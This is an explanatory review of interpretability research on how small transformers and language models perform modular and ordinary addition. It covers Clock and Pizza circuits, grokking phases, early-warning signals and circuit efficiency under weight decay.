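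| a − b | Factor at frequency 1 | Factor at frequency 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 15 | 0.698 | 0.027 |
| 29 | 0.027 | 0.999 |

Adding the two copies raises the lead to 0.023, about 150 times the lead from frequency 1 alone. Frequency 2 has its own weak pairs, such as those that differ by 15, but frequency 1 handles those well.

The copies are redundant circuits. Each is only approximate, but together they can be right on every input. An experimenter who isolated one copy would find errors that the full network doesn't make.

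Zhong and colleagues isolated single copies in Model A, a one-layer network with fixed attention that they trained with p = 59. They kept only the part of the embedding that formed one circle. Overall accuracy fell to 32.8%, and to zero at particular values of a − b, as the formula predicts. With three circles, accuracy was 91.4%. More circles would help any noisy method, so the improvement alone doesn't identify the Pizza algorithm. The dependence on a − b is much better evidence for it.

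### Telling the two algorithms apart

Model B was the same kind of transformer with ordinary, learned attention. Its accuracy with one circle did not vary with a − b, and it scored 100% with three circles. Both complete models answered every question correctly, so Zhong and colleagues had to measure their internals to tell them apart.

*Gradient symmetricity* is the average cosine similarity between a logit's gradients with respect to the embeddings of a and b. A Pizza uses only the sum of the two embeddings, so the gradients should match. In a Clock, the effect of changing a depends on b, so the gradients generally differ. Model A scored 99.37% and Model B scored 33.36%.

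*Distance irrelevance* measures how little the correct answer's logit depends on a − b. Zhong and colleagues took the standard deviation of this logit among pairs with the same difference, averaged it over all differences, and divided by the standard deviation over all pairs. In a Pizza model, pairs with the same difference have the same factor, so the ratio is low. Model A scored 0.17 and Model B 0.85.

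Comparing the full formulas led to the same conclusion for Model A. With a single circle kept, the Pizza formula explained over 99% of the variance in the model's logits, against about 75% for the Clock formula. Model B fitted the Clock formula less closely. With one circle kept, the right answer's logit varied with a + b, although the formula makes it constant. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the network adds the angles almost perfectly but reads off the answer imperfectly.

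To find out what determines which method a network learns, Zhong and colleagues trained many networks with a mixture of learned and fixed attention. An *attention rate* of 1 meant ordinary attention, 0 meant fixed attention, and values in between mixed the two sets of weights proportionally. Most circular networks behaved like Clocks above a certain rate and like Pizzas below it. This threshold rose almost linearly as the network's width increased from 32 to 512 numbers per vector. The researchers' explanation is that the linear layers become more capable as the network widens, while an attention weight remains a single number. At a width of 1,024, they obtained a Pizza even with full attention, but only after several attempts.

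The shift between Clock and Pizza was continuous, which suggests that some networks are hybrids, with some circles working as Clocks and others as Pizzas. Those networks would contain both methods as redundant circuits, rather than using one or the other. A network may also change methods during training. In one network with full attention, a Pizza-like pattern appeared early in training and then faded.

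These results cover only part of what networks learn. Only 34% of the successful one-layer networks and 6% to 12% of the deeper ones arranged their numbers in circles. Zhong and colleagues found lines and more complicated curves in the others, but did not explain the algorithms behind them.

### Accompanying pizzas

Each of the three main circles in Model A came with another circle, which Zhong and colleagues call an *accompanying pizza*. It places the numbers at angles of 2wa instead of wa, so pairs that are nearly opposite on the main circle are close together on this one. The midpoint is then already at angle w(a+b), and no doubling is needed. The accompanying pizza's logit is

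−cos(w(a−b)) cos(w(a+b−c)).

When a and b are nearly opposite on the circle, w(a−b) is close to half a turn, so −cos(w(a−b)) is close to 1. The accompanying pizza therefore promotes the right answer at almost full strength where the main pizza is weakest. When a and b are equal, −cos(w(a−b)) is −1, so the accompanying pizza works against the right answer.

This can still improve the total if the accompanying pizza has less weight than the main one. Suppose its weight is 0.3. The main pizza alone gives a factor of 1 for equal inputs and 0 for exactly opposite inputs. Adding the accompanying pizza changes these factors to 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 and 0 + 0.3 = 0.3. This reduces a large lead on easy pairs but creates a lead on the hardest pairs, which had none.

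Zhong and colleagues found that this formula explained 97% to 98% of the variance in the logits when they kept only an accompanying circle. Model A's accuracy was 100% with all six circles, 99.7% with only the three main pizzas, and 16.7% with only the three accompanying pizzas, compared with 1.7% for random guessing. The 16.7% fits the formula, under which each accompanying pizza pushes against the right answer on about half of all pairs.

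The 99.7% is hard to reconcile with the 91.4% from the earlier test, and Zhong and colleagues do not explain the difference. This may be because the earlier test removed everything except the first three circles, while they also report 99.7% for removing only the accompanying pizzas.

The accompanying pizzas therefore have almost no influence in the finished network. They also can't serve as backup circuits when the main pizzas are missing. But they remain clearly visible in the embedding, so a researcher who looked only there would count six circles and could easily assume all six are equally important.

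Zhong and colleagues offer a conjecture about how the accompanying pizzas arose. The three main circles start as "lottery tickets", parts of the network whose random starting values happen to favour those circles. Early in training, the accompanying pizzas form to compensate for nearly opposite pairs. Weight decay later prunes the network until these pizzas contribute little, but traces stay in the embedding. One supporting observation is that in a fixed-attention network after 600 passes through the training data, removing an accompanying circle lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 97.9%, a larger loss than in the trained Model A. But the drop is less than two percentage points, and it does not show that weight decay caused the pizzas to contribute less later.

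### Are Clock and Pizza one algorithm?

Two later papers with overlapping authors argue that Zhong and colleagues exaggerated the difference. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes Clocks, Pizzas and plain MLPs as versions of one procedure, which it calls the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

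The Chinese remainder theorem breaks a problem with a large modulus into problems with smaller moduli. For example, if an answer modulo 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, each remainder alone leaves several candidates, but only 10 satisfies both. A prime modulus such as 59 can't be split this way. McCracken and colleagues argue that each frequency instead narrows the answer to numbers that lie close together on its circle, and that the output combines these approximate groups.

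They prove that the number of frequencies needed for a given quality of separation grows only logarithmically with the modulus. By their bound, four randomly chosen frequencies of equal weight have at least a one-half probability of giving the right answer a lead of more than 0.4 for a modulus of 59. Seven are enough for a lead of more than 0.7 for a modulus of 3,481. In their experiments, the number of frequencies grew logarithmically in all three kinds of network.

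At this level of description, the Clock and the Pizza share an algorithm, because both combine several frequencies that peak at the same answer. But McCracken and colleagues accept that quite different Clock and Pizza circuits could carry out that algorithm. Their result does not show whether a particular circuit fails on nearly opposite pairs.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and deny that the circuits themselves differ much. They studied the inputs to the MLP's neurons, which are usually close to

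cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ′),

where φ and φ′ are fixed angles for each neuron. If the two angles are equal, the sum depends only on the position of the midpoint between a and b, as in a Pizza. Taken together, such neurons trace out a filled disc. If the angles are unrelated, the neurons keep a and b separate and trace out a torus, the surface of a ring. Neither case produces the Clock's bare circle, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock circuit is possible in theory but does not occur naturally.

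They downloaded Zhong and colleagues' Clock and Pizza models and found the disc in both, with two dimensions explaining over 99% of the variance. They then trained 703 networks of each type. Most neurons responded most strongly when a and b were close together, whether attention was learned or fixed, and the two distributions were very similar. Networks that received the embeddings side by side instead of summed were clearly different and formed a torus.

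This seriously undermines the idea that Model B multiplies its inputs in the attention layer and then works on a clean circle. It also makes the Clock and the Pizza a weaker example of alternative circuits than they first seemed. But the evidence does not show that the two kinds of network are identical. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recalculated Zhong and colleagues' measures and found that the scores overlapped, so neither measure could always classify a network. They still rated the difference in gradient symmetricity between learned and fixed attention as "very strong" on their own statistical scale. Some neurons in the networks with learned attention also contained a term in a + b like the one the Clock's multiplication produces, which they interpret as attention providing a weak form of nonlinearity.

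The networks most plausibly differ in degree. The Clock formula describes an ideal output that several frequencies together can approach. Networks that add their embeddings approach it mostly by the Pizza method, with some help from attention when it is learned. The dispute doesn't undermine the argument that parallel copies correct errors, and may even strengthen it. If networks with learned attention also rely on midpoints, their individual frequencies also weaken on nearly opposite pairs, so they too need the other frequencies to compensate.

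### Circles in language models

Language models do ordinary addition rather than addition modulo 59, but decimal digits also repeat. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. It found that the models represent a number on a *generalised helix*, which combines a straight line for the number's size with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers.

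Researchers tested whether GPT-J uses a helical representation of numbers to add by giving it a problem with the wrong first number and replacing the state at that number with a helix fitted to the right one. At the most responsive layer, this raised the right answer's logit by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the model's real state for the right number. A polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by only 3.09. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, carry the helices for the two numbers, a and b, to the last position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b, and later layers turn it into an answer.

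Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, but a helix for the sum is weak evidence for the Clock over the Pizza, because both end with a point at the angle of a + b. They could not isolate the step that combines the two numbers, and they acknowledge that the models may also use other methods.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) examines that step in Llama-3.1-8B, using questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February, although it represents the months on a circle of twelve and one would expect it to rotate around that circle. It uses the same addition mechanism for weekdays, hours and plain numbers.

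The core of this mechanism is 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP. They fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Setting all 28 to zero reduced accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%, while removing all the layer's other MLP neurons reduced it only to 86%. The neurons with short periods help distinguish the right answer from nearby numbers. When Feucht and colleagues removed just the two neurons that track whether the sum is odd or even, probability moved from the right answer to its neighbours.

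These periods overlap much as the circles in the small networks do. The period-2 and period-5 groups together determine the last digit, which the period-10 group also represents. But no combination of the six groups can distinguish 14 from 114, because every period divides 100. When Feucht and colleagues copied the sum from a question about months into an addition problem, the model did sometimes favour 114 as well as 14.

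Feucht and colleagues also applied this procedure to questions that the model got wrong, such as which month comes twenty months after October. In 63% of these tests, the copied state made the model output the correct sum (here, 30), although it had named the wrong month. This evidence comes from patching a learned subspace, so the objection about dormant pathways applies to it more than to the neuron ablations. If this evidence is right, the model often adds correctly but then fails to convert the sum into a month. Feucht and colleagues did not analyse the conversion, so they can't say whether it is unreliable or another circuit interferes with it.

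## How an exact circuit forms while memorised answers control the output

In 2022, Power and colleagues first reported grokking, the late jump in test accuracy after a network has memorised its training examples. They saw it in two-layer transformers trained on several algorithmic tasks. Barez and colleagues note that researchers have seen grokking almost only in closed domains like these, and that nobody has yet shown that its numerical results hold for training large language models.

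The network may find the general method suddenly at the late jump, or it may have had the method for some time while memorised answers controlled the output. The best evidence comes from the one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues trained to add modulo 113, which ended up with an exact circuit, the Clock algorithm on five frequencies.

The network trained on about 3,830 of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and the researchers tested it on the rest. They set weight decay to 1 and trained for 40,000 epochs, each a single update on all the training pairs. Training accuracy soon reached 100%, but test accuracy stayed low until around epoch 10,000.

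Grokking took much longer with less weight decay, and it did not happen without weight decay or some other form of regularisation. When the network had enough training pairs, training and test loss fell together, without a delay.

### Restricted and excluded loss

Nanda and colleagues tracked the circuit while test accuracy was still low by splitting the network's logits into two parts. A Fourier transform expresses each candidate answer's logit exactly as a sum of waves in a and b. The finished circuit uses only waves in a + b at its five key frequencies. Memorised answers follow no regular pattern, so their contribution to the logits should be spread thinly over all the waves.

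*Restricted loss* is the loss after deleting everything except the waves at the key frequencies and a constant. It measures how well the circuit would perform without the memorised answers.

*Excluded loss* is the loss on the training pairs when the experimenter deletes only the key frequencies. Deleting them barely changes the loss of a network that relies on memory, but greatly increases the loss of one that relies on the circuit. When excluded loss is far above the ordinary training loss, the network is using the circuit even for training pairs it once memorised.

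### Memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup

Nanda and colleagues used these measures to divide the training run into three phases.

| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Continues to fall | Levels off |

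In the first phase, excluded loss falls along with training loss, so the network is learning its answers without the key frequencies.

In the second phase, training and test loss both stay flat, but excluded loss rises, which means the network increasingly uses the circuit to answer its training questions. The memorised answers and the circuit are redundant on those questions, since both contribute to the right answer. The sum of the squared parameters falls at the same time, and Nanda and colleagues conclude that weight decay probably drives the change.

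A network that has memorised 3,830 answers also produces logits for the other 8,939 pairs, which it has not seen, and nothing in training has corrected those logits. On these unseen pairs, the exact circuit pushes the output towards the right answer, while the memorised part pushes it towards arbitrary ones. The two contributions add up in the logits, and at this stage the memorised part contributes more, so the exact circuit is intact but does not yet determine the output.

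Test accuracy jumps in the third phase, when the sum of squared parameters drops sharply and the memorised part shrinks. Training accuracy does not change, because the circuit already answers the training questions without the memorised answers.

Four more networks, trained from different random starting values, went through the same phases. All finished memorising by about epoch 1,400, but the timing of circuit formation and cleanup varied between networks.

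### Was the circuit masked or unfinished?

The measurements by Nanda and colleagues support only part of a popular reading of this experiment, which is that the circuit was already finished while memorised answers controlled the output, and weight decay then removed those answers. Nanda and colleagues encourage this reading when they write that the circuit forms "well before" grokking.

Test accuracy alone can't show whether the exact circuit has formed. In a simplified example, suppose the circuit gives the right answer the same lead over each of the 112 wrong ones, and the memorised part adds independent random amounts to all 113 logits. The right answer has the highest logit if the circuit's lead is large enough compared with the standard deviation of these amounts.

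| | Circuit's lead | Spread of memorised part | Accuracy on unseen pairs | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the jump | 2 | 1 | 31% | 2.8 |
| Memorised part halved | 2 | 0.5 | 91% | 2.8 |
| Circuit's lead doubled | 4 | 1 | 91% | 1.1 |

Halving the memorised part has the same effect on accuracy as doubling the circuit's lead. In the example, a twofold change in the ratio raises accuracy from 31% to 91%, so accuracy can jump without an abrupt change inside the network. Restricted loss distinguishes the two cases because it stays the same if only the memorised part shrinks.

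In the real network, restricted loss began to fall while test loss was still flat, and accuracy with only the key frequencies kept also improved before the full network's did. The circuit could therefore already have answered unseen questions that the network was getting wrong, so it was partly masked. But restricted loss kept falling during cleanup, and its curve bent as grokking began, so the circuit was still unfinished and getting stronger when test accuracy jumped.

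An "unfinished" circuit could still have given correct answers. In the example, the circuit would score 100% on its own with a lead of either 2 or 4, and only its confidence would differ. The real circuit's main shortcoming may have been that it was too weak to outweigh the memorised part, which was still pushing the output towards other answers.

Restricted loss probably also makes the early circuit look better than it was. The waves it keeps depend only on a + b, so keeping them amounts to averaging the logits over all pairs with the same sum. The network can't do this, because it processes one pair at a time. If the circuit was strong on some pairs and weak on others, the averaging would hide the weak ones. Circuits that add their embeddings, for example, are weak on pairs whose two numbers lie nearly opposite on the circle.

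Nanda and colleagues could compute the measure only after training, not at epoch 5,000, because they needed the finished network to identify which five key frequencies to keep.

Some interference from memorisation seems to have survived cleanup. In the final network, replacing the real logits with the Clock's idealised formula lowered the test loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, about a fifth of its original value. The interference was far too small to cause an error, since an average loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ over 8,939 pairs means the right answer had a probability above 99.7% on every pair. Some of the improvement may instead come from the formula smoothing out unevenness in the circuit itself, and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

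No second mechanism was still capable of doing the task, since the network did no better than chance without its five frequencies.

### The same measures on permutations

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) repeated the analysis on a harder task. A permutation of five objects is a way of reordering them, and the network has to work out which single permutation results from carrying out two in a row. There are 120 permutations, so there are 14,400 possible questions. Unlike in addition, swapping the two inputs can change the answer.

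Their main network had one hidden layer and no attention. It learned to represent each permutation as a matrix, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined permutation. The output layer scores every candidate answer by how closely its matrix matches the product. The Clock is a special case of this method in which the matrices are rotations of a circle.

The network used two sets of matrices, each with its own circuit. The first set contains only the numbers 1 and −1, which record whether a permutation amounts to an even or odd number of swaps. Its circuit appeared around epoch 250, but it can only narrow the answer from 120 candidates to 60. The second set consists of four-by-four matrices that distinguish all 120 permutations, and its circuit appeared around epoch 50,000. In the finished network, removing the even-or-odd circuit's contribution raised the loss only to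 0.0006, while removing the four-by-four circuit's contribution raised it to 7.23, which is worse than guessing.

The three phases appeared again, but they partly overlapped. Restricted loss had only started to fall by the end of circuit formation, and test performance jumped during cleanup. The name "circuit formation" is slightly misleading because the circuit was still forming when that phase ended. One separate run grokked in two stages because the network learned different sets of matrices at different times. If the circuit had already been finished, removing memorisation would not have caused the second jump in test performance.

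Chughtai and colleagues also trained networks on several other tasks, including addition modulo 113, and compared each network's test loss with its loss when they kept only the circuit. They averaged the figures over four training runs.

| Task | Network | Test loss | Loss with only the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutations of five objects | Without attention | 0.000010 | 0.00000022 |
| Permutations of five objects | Transformer | 0.00000014 | 0.0000000044 |
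| Addition modulo 113 | Without attention | 0.000016 | 0.0069 |
| Addition modulo 113 | Transformer | 0.00000027 | 0.021 |

On permutations, everything outside the circuit slightly hurt performance, as it had in Nanda and colleagues' network. On addition it helped, which is the opposite of the earlier result on the same task. The effect was small, because the loss without it was 0.021, which still corresponds to a probability of about 98% for the right answer.

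The selection may have missed a weak frequency in one or more of the networks, which would be enough to raise the average. Whatever the reason, the part of a network outside its known circuit isn't always left over from memorisation, so a researcher has to measure its effect before calling it interference.

Across 50 runs on permutations with the same network design, Chughtai and colleagues also found that networks learned different sets of matrices and different numbers of sets. They could not have predicted from the general method alone which version a new network would learn.

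### Seeing hidden progress without knowing the algorithm

According to Barez and colleagues, researchers usually derive measures like restricted loss from the completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. This works for explaining grokking but doesn't help predict it. For modular addition, Nanda and colleagues suggest a partial remedy, computing excluded loss separately for each of the 56 possible frequencies and taking the largest value. The experimenter then doesn't need to know which frequencies the network will use, but still needs to know that it will use frequencies.

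Several papers from 2026 try to do without such knowledge. *ILDR* (Golwala, 2026) looks at the network's state just before the output layer, on labelled questions held back from training. If the network is learning the general method, its states for questions with the same answer should move closer together and farther from those for other answers. Golwala divides the average squared distance between answer groups by the average squared spread within them, and raises a flag when this ratio reaches 2.5 times its value at step 3,000.

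In eight runs on multiplication modulo 97, test accuracy passed 95% between steps 4,200 and 5,900, and the flag came an average of 950 steps earlier. In one run on permutations, the flag came 14,800 steps before test accuracy passed 95%.

The shorter lead is weak evidence of hidden progress. In a separate set of five runs, Golwala recorded test accuracy 200 steps after the flag and found 7%, 32%, 35%, 37% and 99%. Guessing would score about 1%, so in most of these runs test accuracy was visibly rising at about the same time as the flag. The permutation run is better evidence, but it is a single run, and a simple measure of parameter size also gave 12,600 steps' warning there. When the network trained on 40% of the pairs instead of 30%, the flag came 500 steps after grokking.

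Golwala's method needs labelled test questions. Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, use only training examples. They record the probabilities the network gives to the right answers on 100 of these examples, fit a simple linear model to how the probabilities change over a short stretch of training, and raise an alarm when the fit becomes poor. On new runs of modular addition, the alarm detected four of the five networks that grokked, with a median lead of 1,068 steps, but it also went off in six of the twelve that did not grok. On another group of runs, the same rule detected none of the networks that grokked.

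A third signal is how much the order of training updates matters. Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, updates the network on two batches of training examples in both orders and compares the results. If the loss changed at a constant rate in every direction, the order would make no difference. A growing difference shows that the loss surface around the network has become more curved.

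Xu tested this on SCAN, where a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions, and on predicting how deeply parentheses are nested. The signal rose before test accuracy in 11 of the 12 SCAN runs that grokked and in at least 14 of the 15 parenthesis runs.

In the slowest SCAN run, the signal rose at step 3,000, but the network didn't grok until step 115,000. A signal that early is little help in predicting when a network will grok unless one also knows how fast the run is going.

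The signal could also produce false alarms. In Xu's earlier experiments on modular arithmetic, the curvature grew 30- to 50-fold in networks that never grokked. Xu's detection rule requires a tenfold rise and a minimum absolute value, so these networks would meet the first condition.

These signals show that something in the network is changing, but none of them identifies the circuit that is forming. The change could be an exact circuit gaining strength, memorised answers fading, or neither.

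Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, ran the hardest test of such methods, on 466 grokking runs. These included networks that never generalised and runs that Howe had altered to speed up or delay grokking. One detector that used no labels had seemed to give 34,200 steps' warning, but on new runs, with the pass mark fixed in advance, it raised alarms for networks that never grokked. It had been responding mostly to Howe's alterations. On the modular arithmetic runs, no detector of any kind could keep false alarms to 5%, because some networks that never generalised showed more apparent progress than successful ones did before generalising.

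Howe had much more success with a capability whose parts are known. *Induction heads* are attention heads that continue a repeated sequence by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying what came next. They rely on a head in an earlier layer that attends to the previous token. Howe trained 30 small two-layer language models that differed only in their random seeds, and tracked when this previous-token head formed. It formed a median of 975 steps, or about 15% of the training run, before the model could copy repeated sequences. The order in which the 30 models formed the head almost perfectly matched the order in which they learned to copy.

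Howe then chose a forecasting rule and applied it unchanged to new models. The predicted interval contained the right time for all ten models with a different width and less repetitive training data, and for nine of ten trained on a different artificial language. Training loss ranked the 30 original models equally well, but it gave only 50 steps' warning.

This is the best evidence so far that early detection works better when researchers know what to look for. The comparison is indirect, because the failed detector and the successful one were used on different tasks, and copying in a two-layer model is about as well understood as any capability.

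Even here, knowing one part of the mechanism was not enough. Howe designed a language in which attending to the previous token is useful even without copying, and used it to train ten models that had no way of learning to copy. The earlier head formed in all ten, so the original rule would have given ten false alarms. Also requiring some early improvement in copying removed all of them.

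## Why one circuit takes over from another

Progress measures can track one circuit taking over from another, but they don't explain why it happens. In modular addition, the exact circuit and the memorised answers are both correct on every training question, so the training examples give no obvious reason for one to replace the other. Weight decay is the natural candidate, but it isn't clear why penalising large parameters should favour the circuit that also works on unseen questions.

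Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) propose in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* that the exact circuit is more *efficient*, meaning that it produces larger logits for a given parameter size. Larger logits reduce the loss, but larger parameters increase the penalty on parameter size, so training can reduce the sum of the two by strengthening an efficient circuit and weakening an inefficient one.

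### Three conditions and a toy model

On this account, three conditions are enough for grokking. Both circuits fit the training examples, but only one works on new examples. That circuit is more efficient than the other. It also takes longer to learn, so memorised answers control the output at first.

Varma and colleagues checked this with a simulation in which both circuits are ready-made lookup tables and training only adjusts how strongly each one contributes. The logit of a candidate answer is

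w_G·o_G + w_M·o_M,

where G stands for the generalising (here, exact) circuit and M for the memorising one. The exact circuit's output o_G is 1 for the right answer and 0 for all others. The memorising circuit's output o_M is the same on training questions, but on a new question it is 1 for some wrong answer. The right answer to a new question therefore has a logit of w_G and the wrong one a logit of w_M, so the stronger circuit determines the output.

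Each circuit's strength is the product of two subweights, so w_G = w_G1·w_G2 for the exact circuit and w_M = w_M1·w_M2 for the memorising circuit. Training adjusts the subweights separately, changing each in proportion to the other. A strength therefore grows slowly when both its subweights are small. In the simulation, w_G1 and w_M1 start at 0, w_M2 at 1 and w_G2 at 0.005. The first training step raises w_M1 200 times as much as w_G1. Since w_M2 is also 200 times w_G2, the memorising circuit's strength is then 40,000 times the exact circuit's.

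The last ingredient is the parameter size a circuit needs for a given strength. If P is its parameter norm (the square root of the sum of its squared parameters) at strength 1, its norm at strength w is

w^(1/κ)·P.

The form comes from simple networks with κ layers and no biases, where multiplying every parameter by c multiplies the output by c^κ. Weight decay penalises the square of the parameter norm.

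With P_G = 1, P_M = 2 and κ = 1.2, the simulation grokked. The exact circuit started to grow noticeably around step 2,500 and then largely replaced the memorising circuit, while the total parameter norm fell. When the researchers raised P_G to 4, making the exact circuit less efficient than the memorising one, the exact circuit never grew. When they let both circuits learn at the same speed, test loss fell along with training loss. In this model, the more efficient circuit ends up stronger, and whether test loss falls later than training loss depends on how fast each circuit learns.

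### When the optimum is a mixture

Suppose κ = 1 and the two strengths must add up to 5, which fixes the logit on training questions. The penalty is then proportional to w_G²·P_G² + w_M²·P_M². It is smallest when w_G·P_G² = w_M·P_M², so each circuit's strength is inversely proportional to its squared norm. If P_G = 1 and P_M = 2, then w_G = 4 and w_M = 1.

| Exact circuit | Memorising circuit | Penalty if κ = 1 | Penalty if κ = 2 |
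|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 25 | 5 |
| 4 | 1 | 20 | 8 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 31.25 | 12.5 |
| 0 | 5 | 100 | 20 |

When κ = 1, the division with the lowest total penalty keeps some of the memorising circuit, even though that circuit is less efficient. The penalty grows with the square of a circuit's strength, so a little memorisation adds almost nothing to it and lets the exact circuit be weaker, which reduces the penalty by more. When κ = 2, the penalty grows in direct proportion to strength. Each unit of memorisation then adds four times as much penalty as a unit of the exact circuit, so the solution with the lowest penalty has no memorisation.

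This agrees with Varma and colleagues' general theorem. For ordinary weight decay and κ below 2, the best strength for each circuit is proportional to P^(−2κ/(2−κ)). With κ = 1 this is P⁻², which again gives a ratio of 4 to 1. With the simulation's κ of 1.2 it is P⁻³, which gives 8 to 1. For κ of 2 or more, it is best to put all the strength in the most efficient circuit. The theorem assumes that all the circuits produce the same logits on the training examples, and the penalty formula treats their parameters as separate.

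### The critical dataset size

The exact circuit already handles new examples, so its efficiency should stay constant as the training set grows. A memorising circuit has to store nearly every new example, which should make it less efficient. For a handful of examples, memorising should be more efficient than the exact circuit. The two should be equally efficient at some size in between, which Varma and colleagues call the *critical dataset size*, D_crit.

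A simple assumption turns this into a formula. If each memorised example adds a fixed amount c to the memorising circuit's squared norm at strength 1, then P_M² = cD for D examples. The two circuits are equally efficient when cD = P_G², so

D_crit = P_G²/c.

With κ = 1, the ratio of the exact circuit's strength to the memorising circuit's is D/D_crit. At twice the critical size, the exact circuit has two thirds of the total strength, and at half the critical size it has one third. The weight decay coefficient λ doesn't appear in the formula because it multiplies both circuits' penalties equally. More weight decay should speed up the takeover without changing the critical size.

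### Four predictions tested

Varma and colleagues tested four predictions on one-layer transformers that added modulo 113, the same task as in Nanda and colleagues' experiment.

To measure efficiency, the researchers needed networks with only one kind of circuit. They trained the memorising networks on random answers, which follow no rule. For the exact circuit, they trained on large datasets and kept networks in which the waves in a + b made up more than 95% of the logits' norm. As predicted, memorising networks needed larger parameters to reach the same logit when they had more examples to store, while the exact circuit did not. But efficiency varied considerably between random seeds, and the most efficient memorising networks could be more efficient than an exact circuit.

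The second, more surprising prediction is that a network that has already grokked should lose its ability to generalise if training continues on a subset smaller than D_crit, because memorising becomes the more efficient method again. The researchers call this *ungrokking*. They took networks trained on all 12,769 pairs and continued training them on subsets of seven sizes, from 390 to 1,494 pairs, with ten seeds each. On the smallest subsets, test accuracy fell from 100% to nearly zero while training accuracy stayed at 100%. Test accuracy changed sharply with subset size, as predicted.

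The researchers only removed training examples, so this differs from the common case where a network forgets an old task while training on a new one. The exact circuit still gave the correct answer on every remaining example.

The third prediction was that the accuracy left after ungrokking would not depend on the strength of weight decay. The curves for different strengths almost coincided, as they did on most of the nine other tasks tested. This matters because stronger weight decay could plausibly have protected the general method.

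Under the theory, near D_crit either one circuit could take over completely, or the network could settle on a mixture of circuits and reach middling test accuracy, which the researchers call *semi-grokking*. They trained 200 networks, each on 1,500 to 2,050 pairs. At least six clearly ended up semi-grokked, including one with 83% test accuracy. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before improving. One network trained on 1,532 pairs stayed at about 55% for ten million epochs and then reached 100%.

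A single approximate circuit could also give middling accuracy, so the ungrokking runs are better evidence for a mixture. In those runs, the ratio of the exact circuit's logit to the memorising circuit's rose steadily over six orders of magnitude as the dataset grew. This rise is much steeper than D/D_crit, the ratio for κ = 1. Under the same assumption about memorising, matching it would take a κ of about 1.8. However, the logit measurements tend to attribute some of the memorising circuit's output to the exact one.

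The critical size is, as Varma and colleagues write, "an oversimplified concept". Networks that ungrokked on 800 to 1,000 pairs kept about 70% accuracy, but a network trained from scratch needed about 2,000 pairs to reach the same level. Networks that started with the exact circuit also reached a lower training loss on small datasets than networks that started from random weights. The result therefore depends partly on which circuits training has already found.

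In some tasks, even the number of examples does not explain why one circuit takes over from another. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to combine pairs of facts, such as "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle is born in 1964". The training data included the single facts and some of the combined ones. In one run, test accuracy had reached at most 9.2% when training accuracy passed 99%. Test accuracy approached 100% only after about 50 times as many steps.

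Increasing the number of combined facts per single fact made the networks generalise sooner, but adding more of both in the same proportion did not. Efficiency explains this well. With nine combined facts per single fact, a memorising circuit stores ten facts for each single fact, while the general circuit stores at most two copies of each single fact, one for each step of the reasoning. Scaling up the whole dataset leaves that ratio unchanged. In modular addition, however, the exact circuit does not need to grow with the number of training pairs, so dataset size alone changes the relative efficiency of the two circuits.

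### How weight decay can preserve redundancy

A penalty on parameters can favor duplicate circuits over a single one. Suppose n equal copies share the work of producing one logit, so each has strength 1/n. With κ = 1, the penalty is P²/n² for each copy and P²/n for all n together, so three copies have a third of the penalty of one. At κ = 2, splitting a circuit leaves the total penalty unchanged, and above that, splitting increases it. The reduction also requires the copies to have largely separate parameters.

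A network can learn many copies of a modular addition circuit, because the same method works at any frequency. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, tracked these copies in two-layer transformers trained with p = 53. An *algorithmic core* is a small set of directions in a network's activations that is sufficient and necessary for a task, meaning that keeping only the core preserves performance and removing it reduces performance to near chance. Schiffman finds the core by looking for directions that are both highly active and influential on the output.

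The networks grokked around epoch 800, with compact cores of roughly 15 dimensions. When Schiffman continued training to epoch 20,000 with weight decay, the cores grew to about 50 dimensions. When he switched weight decay off after grokking, the cores stayed compact. With weight decay on, the number of dimensions sufficient for the task barely changed, but the number he had to remove to reduce the network to chance rose sharply, as we would expect if the network had added working copies. By the end of training, the number of frequencies the networks used approached the maximum of 26.

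A version of the 1/n argument explains this. The amplitude αₖ at frequency k adds αₖ(1 − cos(2πk/p)) to the right answer's lead over the answer that is one higher. The network needs a certain total lead, and its penalty is proportional to the sum of the αₖ². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the penalty is smallest when each αₖ is proportional to 1 − cos(2πk/p), so every frequency is active. For p = 53, this penalty is about a tenth of the penalty for getting the same lead from the best single frequency. A real network has to beat every wrong answer, not only this one. Because p is prime, the frequencies are interchangeable when all wrong answers count, and the solution with the smallest penalty uses all 26 equally.

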